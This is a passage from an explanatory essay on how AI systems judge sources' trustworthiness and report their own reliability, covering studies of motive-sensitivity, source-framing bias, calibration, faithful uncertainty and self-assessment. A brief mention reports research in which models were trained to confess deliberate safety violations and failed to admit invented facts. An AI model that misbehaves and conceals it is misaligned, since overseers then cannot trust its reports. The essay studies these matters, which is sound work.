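The agent ends up less than 90% sure of the claim, even though the source is right 90% of the time, because the claim was unlikely to begin with and so needed stronger evidence. The agent also learns about the source from the claim, so its trust in the source falls from 0.8 to 0.71. In this model, an affirmation lowers trust in the source whenever the probability the agent gave the claim beforehand is lower than the probability that an unreliable source would affirm it, which here is 0.5.

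That is sensible if the agent's starting view is sensible. But if the agent had wrongly given the claim a probability of only 0.05, the same affirmation would lower its belief in the source to 0.29, and it would probably ignore the source's next warning too. An agent with bad starting beliefs can therefore reason without error and still end up distrusting the people who could correct it. If the agent instead starts from 0.3 and a second, independent source of the same kind also affirms the claim, its belief in the claim rises to 0.97 and its belief in the first source recovers to 0.86. If the second source merely copied the first, its affirmation should change neither number.

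Now suppose that the source, if unreliable, is an advertiser who would *always* affirm the claim. The chance of hearing the affirmation if the claim is false doubles to 0.2. Belief in the claim then reaches only 0.3 / 0.44, or about 0.68, and belief in the source's reliability falls to about 0.55. That belief started at 0.8 in both cases, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.68 comes entirely from what the agent thinks an unreliable source would do, which a single reliability score leaves out.

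If an unreliable source would always call the painkiller safe, then a source that calls it unsafe must be reliable, and the agent can be certain that it is unsafe. Real advertisers are less predictable, so a real agent should not be certain. But the same reasoning explains why people listen when a salesman advises them not to buy.

### Whether language models discount motivated speakers

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make this kind of allowance for motive. They began with a game in which two players estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains. The second player has the harder picture, but sees a number from the first player before settling on an answer. That number is either the first player's advice or the first player's actual guess, which the second player has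 spied on.

In a guessing game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted their guesses less toward another player's advice than toward guesses they had spied on. Both also shifted more when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it. People show the same pattern. But the game was an easy test of vigilance, because the models were told explicitly in the instructions that advice didn't have to be honest. The models became more credulous when asked to reason in writing first. In three of four conditions, they then moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's number, whereas people moved about 35%.

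The next experiment used stories in which someone recommends a credit card, a drug or a house. In the credit card story, the speaker is a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and will earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signs up. For each of the sixteen combinations, the model rated the quality of the offer from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, it rated how much the speaker cares about the listener and how much the speaker would value the bonus.

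Wu and colleagues compared these ratings with a rational model from cognitive science, in which a speaker weighs the listener's interests against her own:

R_joint = λ · R_L + (1 − λ) · R_S.

R_L is the listener's reward from a choice, R_S is the speaker's reward from it, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (pure selfishness) to 1 (pure altruism). Speakers tend to say whatever will lead a trusting listener to choices with a high joint reward. A vigilant listener accounts for this when inferring from the speaker's words how good the offer probably is.

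For example, suppose a good card is worth +1 to the listener and a bad one −1, and the bonus is worth +1 to the speaker. A partner with λ = 0.9 gets a joint reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8 from recommending a bad card, while a stranger with λ = 0.1 gets +0.8. Both get +1 from recommending a good card and 0 from saying nothing. Suppose each recommends the card with probability σ(2 × joint reward), where σ is the logistic function from the reward model's formula. Both then recommend 88% of good cards, but the partner recommends 17% of bad ones and the stranger 83%. A listener who starts out 50% sure that the card is good should be about 84% sure after the partner's recommendation, but only about 51% sure after the stranger's.

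GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the rational model's predictions at 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Llama 3.3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored between 0.79 and 0.88. All four were even closer to people's ratings, at 0.92 or more, so they may have picked up some human habits that the rational model leaves out. Three smaller models did much worse, at 0.29 to 0.61. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, also did much worse, with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini at about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it was the listener in the story but −0.14 when it was advising a user who had heard the recommendation, which is worrying because chatbots advise users.

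The researchers fitted the rational model to each language model's own ratings of benevolence and incentives. A high correlation shows that the language model uses those ratings consistently, but not that the ratings are right. A language model that rated strangers as more benevolent towards us than our partners are could still have a perfect correlation. The comparison with people partly guards against this, since such a model would probably not have matched their ratings.

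For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and had three models rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the benefit of the deal to the channel. Agreement with the rational model almost disappeared. They then added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives for recommending the product. Agreement improved significantly in eight of twelve combinations of model and prompt, but it remained low.

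| Correlation with the rational model | Stories (average) | Advertisements | Advertisements, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

Wu and colleagues think that other details in the transcripts distract the models, and the models tended to follow the rational model more closely on short transcripts than on long ones. Part of the drop may have more innocent explanations. The stories varied only the speaker and the bonus, whereas an advertisement also describes the product, and a model that takes a good description into account isn't necessarily gullible. Every YouTube sponsor also pays, so the models' ratings of incentives and benevolence may have varied less than in the stories, which would lower the correlations even for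 a perfectly vigilant reader. Ratings from people who had read the same transcripts would help settle this.

These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the gap between the stories and the advertisements is still a good reason not to rely on tests that spell out the speaker's motive.

### The same argument under different names

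A source's identity can also bias a model's judgment. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which four models rated their agreement with statements, with and without information about who wrote them. In the results, which Loi discusses in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), the models agreed less with policy statements when told that "a person from China" had written them. In the most extreme case, one model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%, and its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government.

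This could be plain prejudice against a group. But the explanation suggests that the model was reacting to a mismatch between the author and the opinion, and Loi designed a study to tell these apart. He had five chat systems and a separate evaluation system rate six short political arguments under different names, with a fresh request for each rating. There were 2,976 usable ratings in all. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave these average scores for the strength of two arguments about American AI policy:

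| | CODEPINK (an anti-war group) | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 |

Something about the combination of author and argument affected Sol's score, because changing the author's name produced a gap of 0.28 on one text and none on the other. A preference for Republicans would have raised the scores of both arguments under their name, and a better argument would have scored higher by the same amount under both names, so even together these explanations can't account for the result. Some other systems showed similar effects on German and Swiss topics, but GPT-4o showed little or none. Because no version of the texts was anonymous, the study can't show whether Sol marked the argument down for CODEPINK or up for the Republicans.

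In an earlier, less controlled set of conversations, Loi found that one model could count a mismatch between author and position either for or against an argument. Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt at 0.65 with no author, but at 0.60 under the name of a Social Democratic leader, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, reasoning that the case must be strong if it had persuaded even him. Both inferences can be reasonable, but the model gave no rule for choosing between them.

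Loi considers two remedies. One, which he calls Platonic, is to ignore sources by default and judge arguments on their merits. This is easy to audit, because a tester can swap the names and check that the score stays the same. It is also clearly right for a mathematical proof, which anyone with enough skill can check. But most of what a chatbot reads is testimony, and an agent that ignored sources would lose information about how much weight to give it. If a tobacco executive admits that smoking is dangerous, his admission is better evidence than the same statement from an activist, for the same reason that the advertiser's denial was so informative.

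Loi prefers a remedy he calls Liberal, which lets models consider sources under stated rules. For example, a model should show its reasons and give extra credit to someone who speaks against her own interests, provided that she really said it and really suffered for saying it. He thinks nobody could list every such case, because the consequences of disagreeing with one's own side vary so much between parties, countries and institutions. So the rules specify what a model should look for and leave the conclusion to its judgement.

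That judgement may bring back some of the problem, because to notice that a speaker has departed from what people like her usually say, a model needs a view of what they usually say, and that view may be a stereotype. Loi replies that the model should base this view on documented commitments and track records. He also accepts that two systems could follow the rules properly and still disagree. An auditor then can't conclude much from a difference in their scores and has to read the model's stated reasons, which may not be what produced the score.

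The most useful part of Loi's proposal, which is compatible with either remedy, is that models should separately judge how good an argument is, how credible its supposed author is, and whether that author really wrote it. In the CODEPINK case, Sol's written assessment included doubts that the group would have made the argument. The doubts were correct, since the experimenter had supplied the name. But a false attribution doesn't weaken an argument unless its premises rest on the supposed author's word. A developer could have a model rate the reasoning with the name removed, assess the source separately, and combine the two only when deciding whether to believe the conclusion, where the source can be evidence.

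### Reading a teammate from behaviour

An AI agent sometimes has to judge the trustworthiness of a person it works with, and it can use her actions as well as her words. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (2024), Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman looked for observable signs of three qualities that organisational psychologists use to analyse trustworthiness. These are ability (skill at the task), benevolence (wanting to do good to the truster in particular) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable).

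Fifty-four people spent ten minutes in a simple online game set in a supermarket, fetching products for two artificial agents, X and Z. Participants chose which agent to help, found the product and pressed "Collected". They could also give up, or lie by pressing "Collected" without having the product. A lie earned the participant the same 10 personal points as a success but took 5 points from the team. To get a wider range of behaviour, the researchers let some participants see every product from a distance, told others that X was a friend, and told a third group to imagine that their pay depended on their personal score.

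The researchers calculated a score for each quality from the game's logs. Ability was mainly speed, adjusted for the distance to the products. Benevolence toward X was the share of a participant's successful tasks that were done for X. Integrity combined the rates of lying and giving up with how evenly the participant spread them between the agents. A participant who accepted 20 tasks, completed 12 for X and 4 for Z, lied twice and gave up twice would score 0.75 for benevolence toward X and 0.1 each for lying and giving up.

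The agents followed a script, and the researchers, not an AI, calculated the scores afterwards. The experiment therefore tested whether participants' behaviour contains signs that an AI could use. Centeio Jorge and colleagues found that signs of all three qualities were related to trustworthiness. They measured trustworthiness by how many tasks participants completed for X and how often they completed them when asked. But participants' strategies, and their sense of which tasks were worth the effort, mattered more.

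Strategy also makes a participant's behavior an ambiguous sign of her trustworthiness. She may help one teammate more often because she likes that teammate or because the teammate keeps asking for things on the nearest shelf. She may give up on fetching rice because she doesn't keep her promises or because she can't find it. An agent could separate some of these explanations by changing the situation, such as by asking for something far away to see whether she still helps. It would then have to decide what to do with its judgment. *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) examines how an agent should communicate that judgment to its human teammate.

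### Reputation as later vindication

An agent that has never dealt with a source needs someone else's record of it to judge it. The obvious record is how often the source has been right, but someone has to decide what was right, and on disputed questions the only available standard may be majority opinion. A source that disagreed with the majority for good reasons would then get a bad score.

Iyengar (2026), in *Trust via Reputation of Conviction*, tries to avoid this by asking what independent reviewers conclude *after* they have seen the source's own account alongside the original claim. He calls the probability that they end up agreeing with the source its conviction, C. A source's reputation is then

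R = average over its claims of (2C − 1) · w_before · w_after.

The factor 2C − 1 runs from −1, when the reviewers always reject the source's verdict, to +1, when they always accept it. The weights measure how settled the question was before and after the source gave its verdict. Each weight equals 1 − H(p), where p is the probability that the reviewers' consensus calls the claim true, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The weight is 0 when p is 0.5 and rises to 1 when the reviewers are certain (p is 0 or 1).

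Showing reviewers the original claim as well as the source's account is a good precaution. A painkiller seller's summary of a study may convince every reader except those who have read the study. Under Iyengar's measure, the seller gets no credit for the readers he fooled.

The case of Ignaz Semmelweis shows how the formula treats a correct dissenter. In 1847, he told fellow doctors in Vienna that washing their hands would prevent deaths from childbed fever. Most of them rejected the idea, and doctors widely accepted it only after his death. If the reviewers start out 95% sure that handwashing makes no difference, the weight is 0.71.

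If his evidence doesn't change their minds, C is 0.05, and this claim contributes (2 × 0.05 − 1) × 0.71 × 0.71 = −0.46 to his reputation. If it leaves them 50% sure he is right, the second weight is 0 and so is his score. He gets +0.46 only if they become 95% sure he is right, even though handwashing saves the same number of lives in every case.

Iyengar's own table of cases shows that his measure gives a strong negative score to anyone who consistently opposes a settled consensus without shifting it. This contradicts his conclusion that the measure penalises neither innovation nor well-founded dissent. Scores can recover as reviewers change their minds, so Semmelweis's reputation would have been restored eventually. But a hospital using the measure to decide whom to believe in 1850 would have got the wrong answer, while a doctor who simply agreed with the 95% would have had a score of +0.46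 from the start.

Oddly, the formula also gives no credit to a scientist who settles an open question beyond doubt if reviewers were evenly split before the scientist spoke, because w_before is then 0. Iyengar reasonably wants to suspend judgement on claims while they are contested, but multiplying by the earlier weight keeps judgement suspended after they are settled, unless someone updates that weight too.

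The measure also depends on the reviewers being independent, and language models trained on the same web pages may not be. Iyengar suggests that reviewers with better reputations could have more votes, but then those who agree with the consensus decide what the consensus is, and a model trained with the scores as labels would inherit that circularity. The proposal is still theoretical, with no data on how it would rank real sources. It is probably best suited to questions whose answers will soon be clear to everyone, such as whether a piece of software works.

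### Cues and understanding

A model could do well on many of these tests just by associating certain words with certain ratings, much as people judge the trustworthiness of a face in a tenth of a second. Some evidence suggests that wording alone can sway models. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models considering moral dilemmas were far more likely to commit to the same verdict if the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement. The effect came mainly from the word "your", and was large in older models but much weaker in newer ones. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) sets up a similar test for outside sources. It gives models the same wrong answer in wordings that range from "One source suggests" to "According to the verified source", a phrase anyone can type.

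A cue is informative only to the extent that honest and dishonest sources display it at different rates. Suppose that 90% of reliable medical pages list references, and 30% of unreliable ones do. An agent that thinks a page has a 0.8 chance of being reliable should raise its estimate to about 0.92 when it sees references. If the publishers of unreliable pages learn this and 90% of those pages come to list references too, the agent should stay at 0.8. To recognize that references no longer mean much because they are now easy to fake, the agent has to understand why they were a good sign. If it has only learned that they are a good sign, it will keep raising its estimate.

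Researchers could look for this kind of understanding by building cases in which the usual cue points the wrong way:

- A reviewer gets a flat fee whatever she writes. In the rational model, money that doesn't depend on the listener's choice gives her no reason to mislead, so the fee shouldn't count against her. A model that has learned to mark down anyone who is paid would discount her anyway.
- A sponsored reviewer says the product is bad. A model that follows the cue would discount this too, when it should find it unusually convincing.
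- No money changes hands, but the reviewer's sister runs the company. Here there is a motive without any of the words that normally signal one.

An experimenter could also ask the model to predict which card the stranger and the partner would each recommend next week if a rival bank doubled its referral bonus. A model that accounts for people's motives should predict that the stranger is more likely to switch.

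Passing all of these tests would not satisfy Pritchard, who denies that current systems understand anything they produce. But it would be good evidence that a model tracks what makes people trustworthy, which may be all the understanding an agent needs to decide whom to believe. The agent would also have to use that understanding without a reminder, since advertisers are unlikely to provide one. Wu and colleagues' models could reason quite well about a stranger with a $1,000 bonus, but they did better on real advertisements when told to think about the advertiser's motives.

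## How an AI can judge and report its own reliability

A chatbot that judged every web page and pharmacist correctly could still mislead the patient if it presented its guesses in the same tone as its well-founded answers. Even if it were usually right, she wouldn't know which answers to check.

### Rich trustworthiness

Karen Jones included this need in the account of trustworthiness that replaced her goodwill theory. In this 2012 account, a person is trustworthy toward someone in a particular domain if she is competent in it and would treat his counting on her as a compelling reason to do what he is counting on her to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she may act out of love, duty or conscientiousness. But she can't be indifferent or hostile to him, because then his reliance probably wouldn't give her a reason to act.

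A person could meet this definition without anyone being able to tell. Jones calls someone *richly* trustworthy if she is also "willing and able reliably to signal" where others can count on her. Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, quote this definition and explain that without such signals, people who need help have to guess whom to depend on or manage alone, and they rarely ask the trustworthy person. A pharmacist who knows blood thinners well and children's doses badly, and tells her customers so, is more useful than an equally skilled colleague who answers every question with the same confidence.

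Whether a chatbot can treat anything as a reason is as disputed as whether it has beliefs. But Jones's definition also describes behaviour that developers could aim for. The chatbot would need separate estimates of its own competence on topics such as warfarin and tenancy law, and preferably on different warfarin questions. It would also need some idea of what the user is relying on it for, and it would have to signal both in a way she can understand.

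It is easy to overlook what the user is counting on. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* says that a person counts on someone when they make plans based on an expectation and would be worse off if it proved false. A patient about to swallow a tablet and a pharmacy student checking a revision card might type the same question about warfarin, but a wrong answer would harm the patient far more. According to the essay, a river can't adjust to anyone's plans and a dog can anticipate what another dog will do, but only people can notice that someone's plan depends on them and take that into account. A chatbot that treats the patient and the student alike is closer to the river, though it could ask whether the user is taking warfarin now. It can't respond to reliance it can't detect, such as when the patient's mother, who also takes warfarin, relies on the answer in a forwarded message.

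Alfano and Huijts suggest that people signal their trustworthiness by being open about their reasoning and by having others vouch for them. A chatbot can show reasoning, but that reasoning may not be what produced its answer. An outside tester can vouch for the chatbot's overall record on drug interactions. A patient can't reliably judge from either how likely a particular answer is to be right, so the chatbot has to estimate that itself.

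Judging one's own reliability raises an old problem of circularity. To check whether her memory is reliable, a person has to remember how it has done, and to check her reasoning she has to reason. Richard Foley concludes that nobody can get a guarantee that their faculties are reliable without relying on them, so some self-trust always goes beyond what argument can support. Keith Lehrer accepts the circularity more readily. He argues that if I accept that I am worthy of my own trust in what I accept, that belief supports both my other beliefs and itself, much as a keystone supports the arch that holds it up. But someone with terrible judgement may also judge it to be excellent. The same problem arises when a language model rates its own answers, but other people can check its ratings independently by comparing a large number of them with the truth.

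### Calibration

A chatbot is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its statements that turn out true. Suppose it answers ten questions about drugs, each with 80% confidence. It looks calibrated if eight answers are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only five are. But ten answers are too few to tell, because even a calibrated chatbot would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time. Testers therefore need hundreds of answers at each level of confidence.

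Suppose eight of the ten answers are right, and the patient asked one of the ten questions. She knows that most of the answers are right, but not whether hers is one of the two mistakes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call discrimination, matters more for eliminating errors. A chatbot that gave its eight right answers a confidence of 95% and its two wrong ones 20% would be far more useful to her.

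Researchers often measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, results on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached between 0.68 and 0.72 when writing biographies. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

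Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers to see what such scores mean in practice. A quarter of the answers were wrong, calibration was nearly perfect and the discrimination score was 0.71. They then had the simulated model decline to answer whenever its confidence was below a cutoff. Cutting wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions meant withholding 52% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would go from 750 right and 250 wrong to 360 right, 50 wrong and 590 unanswered, so about 12% of the answers it still gave would be wrong. With a discrimination score of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of its right answers, and that share would fall below 5% only at a score of 0.95 or higher.

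### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose avoiding this trade-off by letting the model answer and say how sure it is. They use "hallucination" only for *confident* errors and ask for faithful uncertainty, meaning that the confidence a model expresses in words should match its internal confidence.

To measure internal confidence in an answer, they put the question to the model k times and count how many of the replies contradict that answer:

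confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting replies) / k.

They also measure *decisiveness*, which is how likely a reader would think the answer is to be true, going only by its wording. A language model acting as judge estimates this. For each response, they then calculate

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where the average is over all the claims in the response.

Suppose the patient asks how many days before an operation people usually stop taking warfarin. The standard answer is about five. If the model replies "five" in six runs out of ten and gives other numbers in the rest, its confidence in "five" is 0.6. Suppose she also asks about paracetamol, and in all ten runs the model tells her that it never affects warfarin. This is false, since regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect. With invented figures for decisiveness, the scores might be:

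| Answer | True? | Confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably five days, but I'm not sure." | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| "Five days." | Yes | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| "Paracetamol never affects warfarin." | No | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

"Five days" is true, but stating it without a hedge is unfaithful because the model could easily have given another number. The claim about paracetamol is almost perfectly faithful but false. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only better knowledge can remove them.

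To compare models, Yona and colleagues average faithfulness evenly across levels of confidence, so that a model can't score well just because it finds the questions easy. They report that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. By their formulas, though, such a model's score depends on the wording it uses. A model that always sounded certain would score 0.5, but one that hedged every answer as if it were a coin toss would score 0.75, higher than the leading models, even though the patient would learn nothing from its hedges. They warn against hedging everything equally, so a tester should also check that the hedges vary with the model's confidence.

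They think faithful uncertainty is more attainable than eliminating errors because it only requires a model's words to match its internal confidence. To avoid every error, a model with a finite number of parameters would have to match an unlimited world. A model whose confidence is 0.6 can be faithful by detecting that and choosing words to fit, even if 0.6 is the wrong level of confidence to have.

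This makes the target easier to define, but it may still be hard for a model to hit. A person's blood pressure is a fact about her own body, but she needs a cuff to measure it. Likewise, a researcher who runs the model ten times may clearly see a level of confidence that the model can't access while writing one answer. Developers could get around this by having a program take the ten samples and add the hedge, though that would take more computing.

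How much a faithful answer helps the patient also depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If answers that the model gave in six runs out of ten were right only 20% of the time, "probably" would mislead her even though it faithfully reported the model's confidence. And she needs to know why the model is unsure. If the answer depends on the dose, a follow-up question is needed, but if the model has no good information about the drug, she should ask someone else.

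Knowing its own uncertainty also helps an AI agent decide when to search and how to weigh what it finds. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that search agents look things up too often because they don't recognise what they already know. An agent that can't tell which of its answers are doubtful will either check them all, wasting searches on easy facts, or check none. When a page contradicts its answer, the agent needs a sensible estimate of how likely that answer was to be right in order to weigh the two.

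### Self-monitoring as a condition of trust

Muntean (2019), in *A Metacognitive Approach to Trust and a Case Study*, treats self-monitoring as part of what makes trust in an artificial agent rational. He starts from Ernest Sosa's distinction between having a reliable ability and also having a view of how reliable it is. In Muntean's simplest case, the agent gets a noisy observation and decides which of two states the world is in, such as whether an object points left or right. What he calls *accuracy-trust* is rational if the probability of a correct decision reaches some threshold.

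*Confidence-trust* involves a second process, which runs alongside the decision and outputs a level of confidence in it. Muntean considers this trust rational if

P(correct) ≤ P(correct, given the confidence process).

This formula runs into difficulty when an agent reports its confidence. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time. In half its cases it reports high confidence and is right 95% of the time, and in the other half it reports low confidence and is right 65% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, since reporting confidence doesn't change its decisions. Applied case by case, the formula would make trust rational only when the agent reports high confidence, even though a user should want it to report low confidence at the right moments.

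The benefit comes from how the user acts on the reports. If she follows the agent when it is confident and otherwise asks a pharmacist who is always right, her error rate falls from 20% to 2.5%, but she has to ask roughly half her questions twice. Muntean allows for something like this when he says that an agent with low confidence should be able to output "unable to classify" instead of a guess.

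For machine learning systems he adds *artificial-trust*, which is rational if the agent's design includes certain safeguards. The agent should account for unreliable data and flaws in its own model, and avoid overfitting, which means learning the training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. He mentions dropout, a technique in which a program switches off random parts of a network. If the answer changes a lot between runs, the program can treat it as uncertain. An auditor can easily check whether a system has such a mechanism, but has to test it to find out whether its output deserves any weight.

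### Whether models can predict their own errors

The simplest test is to ask a model whether its answer was right. Two 2022 papers, one by Kadavath and colleagues and one by Lin and colleagues, reported that such self-assessments correlate with correctness. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (2026), Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues found no strong correlation in a similar test of four small models on medical multiple-choice questions. They showed each model its own answer and asked it to output "correct" or "wrong", and separately to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Another AI system had already labelled the answers as right or wrong.

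Many of the models couldn't follow the instructions consistently. MedGemma gave two usable ratings for 58.7% of its labelled answers, and Qwen3.5-0.8B for only 31.5%. Answers with usable ratings may differ from the rest, which makes the lack of correlation hard to interpret. The largest of the four models has about 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the systems most people use. It does show that developers can't assume a model's self-ratings are informative.

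Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess when they had misbehaved. The models learned to admit deliberate safety violations, but not to admit when they had invented facts. Yona and colleagues infer from this that a network can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. They also point out that truth probes often fail on new kinds of statement, and that models sometimes make false claims with high internal confidence.

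That is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't prove the information is missing. A different form of training might have worked, and some researchers think networks do represent truth and that better probes would find it. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call their view a conjecture. They also cite findings that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models but may hallucinate more, which suggests that knowing facts and knowing one's limits are partly separate abilities.

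Even a model that predicts its errors well may have no access to its internal state. It could have learned to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, which anyone could do without looking inside it. Researchers have tried several ways to rule this out:

- They can compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. If the outsider has seen plenty of the first model's behaviour and predicts it equally well, the first model has shown no special access. Binder and colleagues used a cross-model test of this kind and concluded that models can learn about themselves by introspection.
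- They can plant something for the model to detect. In concept injection, which Lindsey used in 2025, the experimenter adds the pattern for a concept, say bread, to the network's internal activity and asks whether the model notices anything. Since the prompt doesn't mention bread, a correct report has to come from the altered activity.
- They can set up a game in which a model does better by using its confidence, for instance by passing on questions it would get wrong. Ackerman (2026) took this approach and reported evidence of *limited* metacognition.

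A model might pass these tests by detecting an injected pattern for bread, yet still be unable to tell a drug interaction it has learned from one it has made up. To find out, a tester would have to alter the model's confidence in a particular drug fact and see whether its hedging changes to match.

### A measure that needs only one answer

Ermilova and colleagues ran the self-rating test as a side experiment. Their main proposal is to look for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity, without asking it anything. They distinguish three properties that people often mix up. *Uncertainty* is how widely the possible answers to a question spread. *Consistency* is how well a set of answers agree, so measuring it takes at least two answers. *Confidence* is how strongly the available signals suggest that a single answer is correct.

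Yona and colleagues compare repeated answers, so what they call confidence is, in these terms, a measure of consistency. If the model gives the same false answer about paracetamol in every run, repeating the question will never expose the error. The model's activity during a single run might reveal it, but this isn't guaranteed.

To look for such signs, Ermilova and colleagues pair a small "student" model with a much larger "expert". Both answer the same questions, and a program compares their answers token by token. If both have "bleeding" as the twelfth token, for example, the student's token counts as correct. The program collects the student's internal activity each time it wrote "bleeding" and finds the direction that best separates the matches from the mismatches. Later, when the student writes "bleeding" in a new answer, its activity along that direction gives a score for how likely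 the expert's token would be to match, without running the expert.

They then combine these scores with traditional signals, such as the probability the student gave its most likely token, into 15 indicators. A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict whether a whole answer is right. They report its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5. On the medical questions, a simple classifier using all 15 indicators scored between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the student.

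Most of this seems to come from the traditional signals. On a toy programming language with eight commands, adding the new scores to the traditional indicators raised balanced accuracy from 0.795 to 0.809, a small but statistically significant gain. On medical questions, MedGemma's gains became significant only when the researchers trained the classifier on answers in which at least 85% of the tokens had a score. The program can score only tokens that occur at least 1,000 times in the data, which for MedGemma meant 851 of 38,926 distinct tokens, so a rare drug name on which an answer depends may well have no score.

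Comparing tokens by position is also crude. If the expert begins with "Ibuprofen raises the risk" and the student with "Yes, ibuprofen raises the risk", the extra word shifts every token after it, and the program may count the rest of a good sentence as wrong. Ermilova and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to decide whether a single token is correct. Judging whole answers proved hard too. One automatic method labelled 6,453 of 6,845 solutions to mathematics problems correct, while another labelled only 3,452 of them correct.

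Although they call the result a measure of trust, what it measures is grounds for reliance.

### Whether a network can be evidence about itself

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient not to take ibuprofen and, when asked to check its answer, confirms it. The confirmation is weaker evidence if the answer and the check tend to be wrong together. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If the check always repeats the answer, agreement leaves the probability that the answer is right at 80%. If the check repeats the answer half the time and is independent otherwise, agreement raises that probability to about 86%.

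Muntean's model represents this as the correlation between the noise in the decision and the noise in the confidence process, but he doesn't say how high it is in artificial agents. In a language model it probably depends on the kind of error. A model that rechecks its answer can catch an arithmetic slip or an unlucky random choice of token, but it is much less likely to catch a falsehood it learned in training, because the check uses the same parameters. A check that brings in outside information, such as a search or a model trained on different data, should do better. The expert in Ermilova and colleagues' method also supplies some outside information.

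A chatbot's report of its own confidence can help a patient judge its answer, even though the same network produced both, if the report has a known relation to the truth. Suppose independent testers find that the chatbot's answers on drug interactions are right 95% of the time when it reports high confidence and 65% of the time when it reports low confidence. Its report is then good evidence about whether an answer is right. The reason to believe the report comes from the testing, because the network could not supply that reason itself.

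That reason applies only to questions like the ones they tested. Ermilova and colleagues found that their classifiers sometimes, but not always, transferred well to other models and subjects. If the patient asks about a drug released after the tests, the chatbot may report high confidence as readily as before, even though nobody has checked how often it is right on such questions.

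## Training costs for consistency and sincerity

Independent testers can find out how much a chatbot's reports of its own confidence are worth, but testing alone doesn't improve the reports. Developers can try to improve them in training. They already add a penalty for drift when they train a model by reinforcement learning, and they could add further terms for the properties that make an informant trustworthy:

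total cost = prediction cost + a × inconsistency + b × insincerity + c × inauthenticity + d × reliance on poor sources.

The prediction cost is what developers were already minimising. Inconsistency and insincerity are faults in the model's own answers, while inauthenticity and reliance on poor sources concern the messages and documents it receives. The formula is an illustration that combines separate lines of research. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) similarly proposes that training should also optimise for accountability to evidence.

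The weights a to d set how much each term adds to the total. Suppose a change to the network would raise its prediction cost from 2.00 to 2.05 and lower its inconsistency from 0.09 to 0.01. If a = 0.5, the total rises from 2.045 to 2.055, so training avoids the change. If a = 1, the total falls from 2.09 to 2.06, so training makes the change. Because the terms are added together, a model can also lower its total cost by becoming more consistent while remaining just as insincere. A training program can only use terms it can calculate, and inconsistency is easy to calculate but insincerity is much harder.

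### What a penalty for inconsistency does

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin. Asked separately, it gives 0.5 to the claim that ibuprofen does *not* raise the risk. The two numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. A simple penalty is

inconsistency = (P(claim) + P(negation) − 1)²,

which here is 0.3², or 0.09. Training could remove the penalty by lowering both numbers equally, to 0.65 and 0.35.

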